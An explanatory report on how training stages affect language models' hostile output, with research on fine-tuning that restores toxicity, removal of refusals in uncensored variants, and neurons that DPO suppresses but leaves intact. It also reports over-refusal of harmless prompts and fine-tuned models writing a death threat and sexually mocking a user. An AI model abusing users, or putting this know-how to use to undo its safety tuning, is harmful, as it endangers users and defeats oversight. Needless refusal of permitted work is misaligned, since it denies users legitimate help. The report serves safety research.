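# Training language models on hostile or abusive text: what is feasible and what safety tuning suppresses

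## Hostile text, chat models and the stages of training

A language model is a program that predicts text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, and writes by choosing one token at a time. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and some of that text is abusive. A model that learns to predict abusive text also learns to produce insults, slurs and threats. Companies that offer chatbots then train the model further to stop it from producing such language.

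*Hostile text* is text that insults, threatens, demeans or harasses a person or group, whatever its source. *Safety tuning* covers any later training that aims to reduce harmful output. How deeply that tuning changes a model and how deliberate training on abuse affects one are both empirical questions.

### Four abilities that come apart

People often use "toxic model" to refer to any of four behaviours: recognising abuse, writing it on request, writing it when nothing in the request called for it, and directing it at the user. A forum moderator needs only a model that can recognise abuse, for instance by identifying a comment as a threat. A novelist who wants dialogue for a bully needs a model that writes abuse on request but never directs it at the novelist.

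In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to follow instructions, and compared the *toxicity* of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with that of GPT-3. Toxicity here means the score an automatic classifier gives a text for being rude, hateful or abusive. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The tuning had made the model better at doing what people asked, whether they asked for respectful or toxic language, so which model was less toxic depended on the prompt.

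A refusal can also hide a model's ability to recognize harmful text. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) notes that a heavily safety-tuned model will probably refuse even to translate a harmful prompt. Such a model presumably detects the harm well enough, but it is no use to a translator working on a harassment case.

Abuse aimed at the user is the hardest of the four to identify from toxicity scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that toxicity classifiers mostly score a sentence without considering the sender, the target or the rest of the conversation. A threat gets the same score whether it is a line in a play, a quotation in a police report or a chatbot's reply to a teenager.

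### The stages of training

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting *base model* continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a current example in unusual detail, since its developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, divides Olmo 3's pretraining into a general phase on a large corpus, a "midtraining" phase on targeted, higher-quality data, and a phase that teaches the model to handle longer inputs.

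Most hostile text enters a model's training data during pretraining. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found that 4.3% of documents in the web corpus used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, were toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open imitation of that corpus. OpenAI's corpus had the higher figure even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude offensive Reddit communities.

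Developers can also remove hostile text at this point by running a classifier over the corpus and dropping what it flags. However, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues that simply filtering out unsafe content can impoverish a model and leave it unable to handle unsafe inputs.

In the next stage, *instruction tuning*, the developer trains the base model on example requests paired with good answers to produce a *chat model*. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus. These examples contain hostile text only if someone wrote it or allowed it.

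In *preference training* the model learns from comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank outputs, trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. A cheaper method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the reward model. As *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes it, the data consist of triples: a request $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The standard loss for one triple is

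$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen reference model (usually a copy from before this stage), $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each compared with the reference model. Hostile text can appear here as the rejected answer, so the model may read a good deal of abuse while learning to avoid it. Nothing in the formula asks the model to lose the ability to write the rejected answer. It only asks for a gap between two probabilities.

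*Refusal training* teaches a chat model to decline requests that its developer counts as harmful. Good data for it include harmless look-alikes, because a model that sees only harmful requests may start refusing anything that resembles them. Neuwinger and colleagues build such pairs by cutting the harmful words out of a request, leaving a template, and filling the gaps once with harmful terms and once with benign ones. Their tests of released models give a sense of the trade-off. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with 0.4% of translated harmful prompts from one test set but refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT complied with 4.2% and refused 3.2%. (The refusal figures probably overstate the problem, since safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed that a "harmless" prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.)

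A *helpful-only model* is a chat model trained to answer every request, without refusal training. InstructGPT was an early example. Its developers let it produce harmful output when users asked for it, left refusals for later work, and said that generating toxic text on request has legitimate uses, such as producing training data.

The stages of training interact. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took two copies of a partly pretrained small model and trained one on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and the other on 500 million tokens of safety-related text. Both copies then went through identical instruction tuning and DPO. The copy trained on safety text ended with an overall refusal rate of 69.1%, against 59.0% for the other. DPO lowered refusal in both. Its preference data came from a general-purpose collection, and preference training makes a model safer only if the preferences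 are about safety.

After a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone who can download them can continue to train it. People do so to add languages, to change style, or to produce *uncensored variants* that refuse less. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. Only $B$ and $A$ change during training. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of a rank-$r$ correction as $r \times (\text{inputs} + \text{outputs})$ numbers. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs therefore needs 65,536 trainable numbers at rank 8 instead of 16,777,216, which is 256 times fewer. For the whole of GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers and a third of the graphics memory. These savings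 make it practical for hobbyists to fine-tune released models. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) retrained models of two to eight billion parameters for *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* using a single modest graphics card in an online notebook service.

### How researchers measure toxicity

In the usual toxicity test, a researcher gives the model a prompt, lets it write a short continuation, and runs the continuation through a classifier that scores its toxicity from 0 to 1. The toxicity rate is the share of continuations whose score reaches a threshold, most often 0.5.

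For most of a decade, the standard classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that will probably make other people quit the conversation. Jigsaw built the service for comment sections. However, its engineering head, Lucy Vasserman, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate model output and cut harmful training data. The service closes after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

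RealToxicityPrompts, the test set from Gehman and colleagues, contains 100,000 sentence openings from web text, most of them innocuous. The model writes 25 continuations for each. Two numbers come out: the average of the worst score per prompt, and the probability that at least one of the 25 reaches 0.5. It is easy to misread the second number. GPT-3 got 0.50 on non-toxic prompts, which sounds as if half its output was abusive. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance per continuation would be enough to produce that figure. (Uneven risk would put the average somewhat higher.)

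Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built the *ToxiGen* dataset by showing GPT-3 example sentences about a minority group and having it write more like them. The dataset has 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half toxic and half benign, and 98.2% of them contain no slur or profanity. For part of the dataset, they paired GPT-3 with a classifier during writing to find sentences that the classifier would misjudge. Researchers use ToxiGen to train classifiers and to test language models.

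How a researcher summarises the scores can decide which model looks worse. Suppose two models each write ten continuations, with these invented scores:

| Model | Scores | Mean | Rate above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.22 | 20% |
| B | 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.48, 0.49 | 0.44 | 0% |

Model B's mean toxicity score is twice model A's, but its rate of abusive outputs is 0%, compared with 20% for model A. Both measures are correct, because model A's outputs are usually polite but occasionally abusive, while model B's are always mildly unpleasant. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises model B's rate to 80% and leaves model A's unchanged. Hawkins and colleagues report rates above 0.5 but compare models on the continuous scores, partly because applying a threshold loses this information. They also use a different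 classifier, with a narrower definition that covers only abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or gender. A plain personal insult may not count, so their rates are not interchangeable with Perspective's.

Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score of 0.9 means. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that the calibration assumed a half-toxic, half-clean collection, which no real corpus resembles. A score that means a 90% chance of toxicity in an evenly split collection means only about a 16% chance in a corpus where 2% of texts are toxic, if the toxic and clean texts are otherwise like those in the split collection. Rankings of models can still hold, provided the test stays the same, but statements such as "4.3% of documents are toxic" are less reliable than they look.

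Jigsaw retrained Perspective without versioned releases. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net drop of 49% in prompts that counted as toxic. An old model and a new one can therefore get different toxicity scores only because the classifier changed between the two tests. Some developers have also used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. The evaluation then repeats the filter's mistakes, including its well-known errors on minority speech, and doesn't reveal them.

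### Where hostile training text comes from

Outside ordinary web crawls, forum archives are the largest concentrated source of hostile text. The best known is from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) published over 3.3 million of its threads, with 134.5 million posts from June 2016 to November 2019, and developers have since trained language models on the board's posts. The Perspective classifier gave only 37% of the posts a toxicity score above 0.5, though it probably misses some abuse written in the board's coded slang.

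Labelled hate-speech sets are far smaller. Hartvigsen and colleagues list ten of them, with between 2,934 and 80,000 texts each. In the largest, a set of tweets, only 7.5% of the texts are labelled as hate. Researchers built these sets to train detectors, but they are useful for experiments because somebody has checked what each text is. Generating abuse with a model, as in ToxiGen, lets researchers produce many texts and choose which group they target, but the texts reproduce the patterns of the model that wrote them.

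The format of the hostile text matters as well as the amount. Forum threads record people answering one another, often with insults aimed at the previous poster, so they give a model examples of attacking the person it is talking to. ToxiGen consists of standalone statements about groups and has few such examples.

### What the evidence has to settle

Safety tuning might erase what a model learned from hostile text, or only suppress it. If the ability to produce such text is only suppressed, a clever prompt or a little unrelated fine-tuning might bring it back, which should not happen if it has been erased. In an early study of the problem, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text. The probability of at least one toxic output in 25 unprompted attempts fell from 0.33 to 0.09, but with toxic prompts it was still 0.59. They asked whether a language model can ever fully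 "forget" toxic pretraining data.

In the same set of experiments, further training on toxic documents raised GPT-2's unprompted figure from 0.33 to 0.93. This increase is unsurprising, but it is much less obvious whether training on abuse also makes a model less accurate, better at spotting abuse, or harmful in ways that its training text never contained.

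## Measurements of released models: what tuning removes and what brings it back

Gehman and colleagues did their own clean-up training on GPT-2. The obvious way to find out what a company's safety tuning does is to compare its chat model with the base model it was made from, which anyone can do if the company releases both. Hawkins and colleagues did this in 2024, then trained the chat models a little more on harmless data and measured again.

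The study is now dated, since its 28 models come from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families of 2023 and 2024. The largest has about eight billion parameters. Six are chat models released by Meta, Google and Microsoft, and four are base models, because Microsoft did not release base versions of its two Phi models. Hawkins and colleagues made six more by fine-tuning the chat models, and took the remaining twelve from Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

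Each model received 2,400 prompts. A thousand were random openings from RealToxicityPrompts, another thousand were openings from the same set that scored above 0.75 for severe toxicity, and the last 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. For each prompt the model wrote up to 50 tokens, roughly 40 words, always picking the most likely next token. A hate-speech classifier then scored the answer, and a score above 0.5 counted as toxic. Since each prompt produced only one answer, the study measures what a model typically writes and would miss abuse that turns up once in 25 attempts.

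### Before and after harmless fine-tuning

Hawkins and colleagues did the extra training on Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 example requests and answers from the company Databricks. It covers everyday tasks such as answering questions and summarising, and nobody deliberately added toxic text to it. They trained on the collection once, using LoRA. The table shows the share of answers the classifier labelled toxic at each stage.

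| Model | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' tuning lowered the rate in all four cases where there is a base model to compare. Google's tuning of Gemma-2-2B lowered it from 6.6% (about 158 answers) to 0.6% (15 answers). Training on Dolly then raised it to 6.0% (144 answers), restoring 90% of what the tuning had removed. Llama-3.1-8B regained 3.2 of the 3.7 percentage points it had lost.

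Gemma-2B is harder to describe as a model returning to its old state. It lost 3.9 points in Google's tuning and gained 7.7 from Dolly, so it ended up well above its own base model. Llama-2-7B is the exception in the other direction. It had the highest rate of any of the six chat models to begin with, and Dolly left it roughly where it was. (The paper's text gives a fall of 0.1 points and its table a fall of 0.5, but the statistical analysis found no credible difference either way.)

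All these totals depend heavily on the mix of prompts. The severe prompts make up 42% of the test but account for about two-thirds of the base Gemma-2-2B's toxic answers. On the thousand random openings, the model's rate was 1.5% before Google's tuning, 0.2% after it and 1.4% after Dolly. The pattern is the same as in the totals, but someone using the base model for ordinary writing would have met abuse much less often than 6.6% of the time. The topic sets are noisy because they have only 100 prompts each. Llama-2-7B gave toxic answers to 7 of the gender prompts as a base model and 15 as a chat model, against the overall trend, but a difference that size could easily be chance.

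The prompts are also partial sentences, unlike most of what people type into a chatbot. A chat model may finish the sentence, comment on it or decline to continue, and the classifier scores whatever text it produces. Nobody in this test insults the model, asks it for a threat or argues with it for twenty turns, so the rates are poor evidence of how it would behave in those situations.

Larger models, including the frontier models of 2026, might change less when fine-tuned on the same amount of Dolly data. Hawkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models of one to seven billion parameters forgot more during fine-tuning than larger ones did.

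### Variants that people download

The twelve models from Hugging Face show what happens when other people fine-tune the chat models for their own reasons, often with data they don't describe. Hawkins and colleagues chose two popular variants of each chat model.

Some of these were uncensored variants, and their results were uneven. One based on Llama-2-7B gave toxic answers 10.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the original base model. A similar variant of Gemma-2-2B did so only 0.8% of the time, close to the 0.6% of Google's own chat model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the two makers may have used different data, but the documentation neither confirms nor rules this out. The type of prompt could also explain the difference. Half a sentence of web text contains no request to refuse, so a variant could have lost all its refusals and still tend to continue such text politely. If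 so, refusing requests and avoiding abusive language are separate effects of tuning, and one can be undone without the other.

Fine-tuning for other purposes also changed the rates. A version of Gemma-2B for customer support scored 2.4%, up from 1.1%. On the severe prompts, a Chinese-language version of Llama-3.1-8B gave toxic answers 10.2% of the time and a German-language version 5.7%, compared with 7.2% for Meta's original. The direction of these changes would have been hard to predict. None of the twelve variants' documentation included safety test results, so people downloading them could learn the rates only by testing the models themselves.

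### Refusals and the toxicity of the remaining answers

Many safety tests use requests instead of sentence openings, and report how often the model refuses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined what the refusal rate doesn't measure. They used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. A grading model classifies each reply by whether it gives substantial help with the request.

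They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on Alpaca, another harmless instruction set. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. In every case the model fulfilled more unsafe requests than before, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. After four passes over Dolly, a Llama model might fulfil 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A researcher who trained one model per method and tested it once could mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the methods.

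Fraser and colleagues may have started from base models. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the releases without "Instruct" in their names, which are the base models. If they used these, part of the increase may come from a base model learning to answer requests at all.

Fraser and colleagues also used Perspective to score the toxicity of replies that counted as fulfilling requests in the hate-speech part of the benchmark, which covers insults, threats and obscenity. As Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on more of Dolly, its answers became more toxic on average and varied more in toxicity. Their mean score was only about 0.3, but some scored far higher. Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled more requests after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

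For example, when asked for insults to use on a relative at a family dinner, Mistral-7B produced a list of crude ones, which scored 0.899. Llama-3.2-1B produced a harmless remark about the economy, which scored 0.040. The grading model marked both replies as fulfilling the request, so both would count as the same failure in a refusal rate.

Toxicity scores have the opposite weakness, because they can count a refusal as toxic. When asked for something cruel about Asian students, the fine-tuned Llama model once refused and scolded the user for being xenophobic, and once wrote the xenophobic text. The refusal scored 0.548 and the abuse 0.654, so both count as toxic at the usual threshold of 0.5.

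Refusal rates can rank two models in the wrong order, because a model that refuses more requests for abuse can still produce more of it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one model refuses 40 of 100 requests and writes something vicious in 6 of the other 60 cases, mostly because it is bad at the task. If a second model refuses 85 and writes something vicious in 12 of the other 15, it produces twice as many vicious responses despite refusing more than twice as often.

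Fraser and colleagues found a milder version of this in GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune through a web page. After training on Dolly or Alpaca, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards. (The training log shows a check against usage policies before the new model becomes available.) But some of its answers were more toxic than the original model's. One was a death threat about voting. In another, the model called itself a digital assistant and mocked the user's body in sexual terms. The original model produced nothing like this in their tests. Someone who measured only the refusal rate would have concluded that fine-tuning improved the model.

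Well-meaning developers who fine-tune a model on Dolly or Alpaca can accidentally make it refuse fewer unsafe requests. People who set out to remove refusals remove more of them. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which chat models refused every unsafe request before training on harmful examples and only about 1% afterward.

### Why harmless data might have this effect

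Hawkins and colleagues propose two explanations, each with its own prediction. If fine-tuning undoes a model's safety tuning, the model's toxicity rate should move back towards that of its base model. If the model is learning patterns from the new data, different models trained on the same data should end up with similar rates, whatever their base models were like.

Their results slightly favour the second explanation. The six chat models moved closer together, from a range of 0.6% to 6.3% before training on Dolly to 5.8% to 8.8% after it. They showed little sign of moving towards the rates of their own base models. Of the four models that can be compared, Llama-2-7B had the most toxic base model but ended with the lowest rate, while Gemma-2B had the least toxic base model but ended with the highest. Four models and a single pass through one dataset are too little evidence to settle the question,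 though, and both processes could be happening at once.

Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself, then fine-tuned the model on those. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and with Dolly's questions it even fell after the first pass. LoRA fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to cause the damage, and something about unfamiliar answers is needed. They cite earlier work in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics did the most harm, which suggests that the format of an answer may matter along with its content.

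This still doesn't separate forgetting from learning, because training a model on its own answers teaches it little that is new and also overwrites little of what it already has. The output scores would be much the same in either case, and they can't show whether the information is gone or just unused. However, researchers who look inside such models find that they can still read harmfulness there.

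### OpenAI's rules on abuse

Developers have never aimed for a model that cannot write an insult. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The April 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Neither the businesses that build on the model nor the people who use it can switch off rules at the highest level, "platform". Other rules are defaults that apply until somebody with enough authority asks for something else.

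The rule against abuse is a default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for a roast, meaning comic insults about themselves, which the model should generally provide. A request for help with making a bomb, by contrast, crosses a hard safety boundary. The default therefore applies mainly to abuse that its target didn't ask for.

OpenAI's Model Spec has separate rules for hate speech and abuse. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which include "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" and "Don't engage in abuse". Under another heading, the model should comply when a user supplies restricted or sensitive text and wants it transformed, for instance translated. That ought to help the translator with a harassment case, but the examples of restricted and sensitive content in thezvi's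 summary are dangerous information, personal data, erotica and gore, so the headings don't make clear whether an abusive letter would qualify.

A toxicity rate is an awkward measure of success under rules of this kind. Perspective would give a good roast a high toxicity score, even though the roast is correct output under OpenAI's rules.

### Hate and harassment scores in system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how the developer tested it. OpenAI's cards include a score for hate, and older cards also include a separate score for harassment. Each score is the share of test conversations in which the model's output did not break OpenAI's policy. A refusal or a polite answer passes, and a roast should too if the policy allows it.

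OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, gives a hate score of 0.982 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.965 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the versions that went into ChatGPT that month. OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations, concentrating on cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran the models without the additional filters used in the product. Sol's score therefore does not mean that 1.8% of its ordinary conversations contain hate speech.

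The scores are also less precise than their three decimal places suggest. The hate row for the six models in that update contains only the values 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965. A test with 57 conversations would produce exactly these scores for zero, one and two failures, and 57 is the smallest number that fits. If the test is that small, Sol and Luna differ by a single conversation. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in hate between Sol and the model it replaced, which had scored 0.965.

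Comparing scores from different cards is worse because OpenAI changes its test sets, graders and policies over time. It warns that earlier scores are generally not comparable. Comparing the same model's scores in two cards shows how large the problem is.

| Model and test | Score in earlier card | Score in later card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, harassment | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, hate | 0.839 | 0.808 |
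| GPT-5.3 Instant, hate | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, hate | 0.827 | 1.000 |

The first two rows compare the GPT-5.1 card of November 2025, in which OpenAI first reported the figures, with the GPT-5.5 card. The other two compare the GPT-5.5 Instant card, in which OpenAI merged harassment into hate, with the August update. GPT-5.5 Instant went from failing about one conversation in six to failing none. A change in the model could explain some of that, since OpenAI retests the latest version of each model. But GPT-5.3 Instant made a similar jump, so a change in the test seems the more likely cause. Comparing scores across successive cards may therefore overstate progress on hate speech.

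Comparisons within one card are fairer, and they do not show steady improvement. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the reasoning version fell from 0.815 to 0.747 on harassment and from 0.883 to 0.839 on hate, while the faster "instant" version improved on both. In the GPT-5.5 card, the harassment score rose from 0.706 for GPT-5.1 to 0.822 for GPT-5.5. The hate score rose to 0.943 for GPT-5.4 and then fell to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated that last figure and added a footnote about it.

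OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better in all its safety evaluations, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. The drop in needless refusals matters because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Astra also resisted far more jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In one set of violent requests, it refused 94.7%, compared with 21.6% for Sol. The gap is partly due to the test's design, since OpenAI had created the attacks to defeat earlier models. The fixed jailbreak tests cover biology, violence and cybersecurity but not hate speech, so they can't show how hard it is to trick Astra into writing slurs.

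The available figures for Anthropic's Claude models are broader. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model replied harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that violate Anthropic's rules, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore gave harmful replies about 2.2% of the time, nearly three times the rate of about 0.8% for Opus 4.6. These figures pool many kinds of request, including ones about illegal drugs and self-harm, so a model could get worse on one of these while getting better on hate speech. In its card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports performance similar to that of its previous models on prompts about its usage policy.

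OpenAI's tables compare released chat models with one another. They leave out the base model and any copy fine-tuned by a customer, so they don't show changes like Gemma-2-2B's drop from 6.6% to 0.6% or its later rise to 6.0%. The closest evidence for a closed model is Fraser and colleagues' small test of GPT-4o-mini, but the effect they wanted to measure can't be separated from the effect of OpenAI's own safeguards.

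## Studies of model internals: what safety tuning changes

Tuning can *erase* a model's ability to write threats only by removing something the model needs to write them, such as learned associations between an angry sentence and the insults that tend to follow it. Tuning that *suppresses* threats leaves those associations in place but makes the model less likely to use them.

Researchers can look for this difference inside a model in two ways. They can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether the text is toxic, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They can also change some of those activations and see whether the model writes differently. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence about what the model uses, because a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information.

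### The DPO loss

Much of the detailed work on toxicity concerns DPO. The loss shown earlier is easier to follow if the log-ratio for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ has its own symbol:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_c) - r(y_r)\,]\big)$$

The log-ratio $r(y)$ compares the model in training with the frozen reference model. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if its probability is unchanged. In detoxification, the chosen answer $y_c$ is clean and the rejected answer $y_r$ is toxic. As before, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference and $\sigma$ maps its input to between 0 and 1, so the loss approaches zero as the gap between the two log-ratios grows.

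At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the clean answer and −3 for the toxic one. The clean answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the toxic one about a twentieth as probable. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, which $\beta$ scales to 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474.

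For a 20-token answer, a twentyfold drop in probability requires an average drop of only 14% in the probability of each token. The loss would also be 0.474 if the log-ratios were +5 and 0, and the toxic answer would then be as probable as before training. Experiments are needed to show whether models keep the ability to write the toxic answer in practice.

### Neurons that promote toxic words

The first detailed answer came in January 2024 from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 medium, a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers. For each token, the model carries a list of 1,024 numbers, called the *residual stream*, from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the list twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds the output of its 4,096 neurons:

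$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The neuron's activation $m_i$ tends to be larger when the current state $x$ matches the key more closely, and a larger activation adds more of the value vector to the stream. Each value vector makes some words more probable and others less.

To find the neurons that promote abuse, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Several promoted a recognisable family of words, such as profanity or terms for calling someone stupid. To check that the vectors affected what GPT-2 wrote, they subtracted one of them from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 especially provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts.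 This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245.

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one they had pushed towards toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.208. The weights barely changed and the toxic value vectors stayed practically the same, but the model activated those vectors less strongly. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream out of the region that matches the toxic neurons' keys. They call this shift an "offset" that lets the model "bypass" the toxic regions.

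For the conference version of the paper, Lee and colleagues added Llama-2-7B, whose MLP blocks contain gates that can block a neuron's output. After DPO its toxic vectors were also intact, but the gates let less of them through. Its toxicity score fell from 0.359 to 0.138.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the surviving neurons could still produce abuse. Strengthening a handful of them in the tuned GPT-2, without retraining, raised the score to 0.458, about where it had started. This is good evidence that DPO had suppressed the ability in GPT-2. In Llama 2, similar changes restored less than half of the lost toxicity, so the toxic neurons they had identified were probably only part of the explanation there.

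### Small changes in very many neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect comes from those neurons. (Lee is also a co-author.) They trained four base models with DPO on the same pairs and recorded each neuron's average activation in the tuned models. Then, using a method called activation patching, they set a chosen group of neurons in each original model to the recorded values and left everything else unchanged. If DPO works by weakening the activation of toxic neurons, patching those neurons should make the original model nearly as non-toxic as the tuned one.

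It did not come close. The table shows average toxicity scores from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used. The toxic neurons here are the 256 whose value vectors best match a toxicity probe.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Original, toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Original, four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
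| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. The share is highest in GPT-2, where Lee and colleagues first found the bypass. Under a stricter definition that counts only neurons that visibly promote toxic words, Gemma has just three toxic neurons, and they account for 0.4% of the reduction.

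The last column shows the effect of patching four much larger groups of neurons. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity, and by whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. (The activation functions in these models allow small negative values.) A negative activation reverses a neuron's effect. Suppose a value vector has a component of −0.5 in the toxic direction and the neuron's activation is −0.10. Their product is +0.05, so the neuron adds a little toxicity even though its value vector points away from it. If DPO moves the activation to −0.06, the contribution shrinks to +0.03.

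| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Effect before DPO | Activation after DPO | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | positive | adds toxicity | lower | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| towards toxicity | negative | reduces toxicity | further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| away from toxicity | positive | reduces toxicity | higher | 3.2% | 24.6% |
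| away from toxicity | negative | adds toxicity | closer to zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The bypass account covered only neurons like those in the first row. The shares are percentages of the neurons whose contribution moved away from toxicity. These neurons make up 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, depending on the model. The rest moved slightly towards toxicity, which cancelled much of the reduction.

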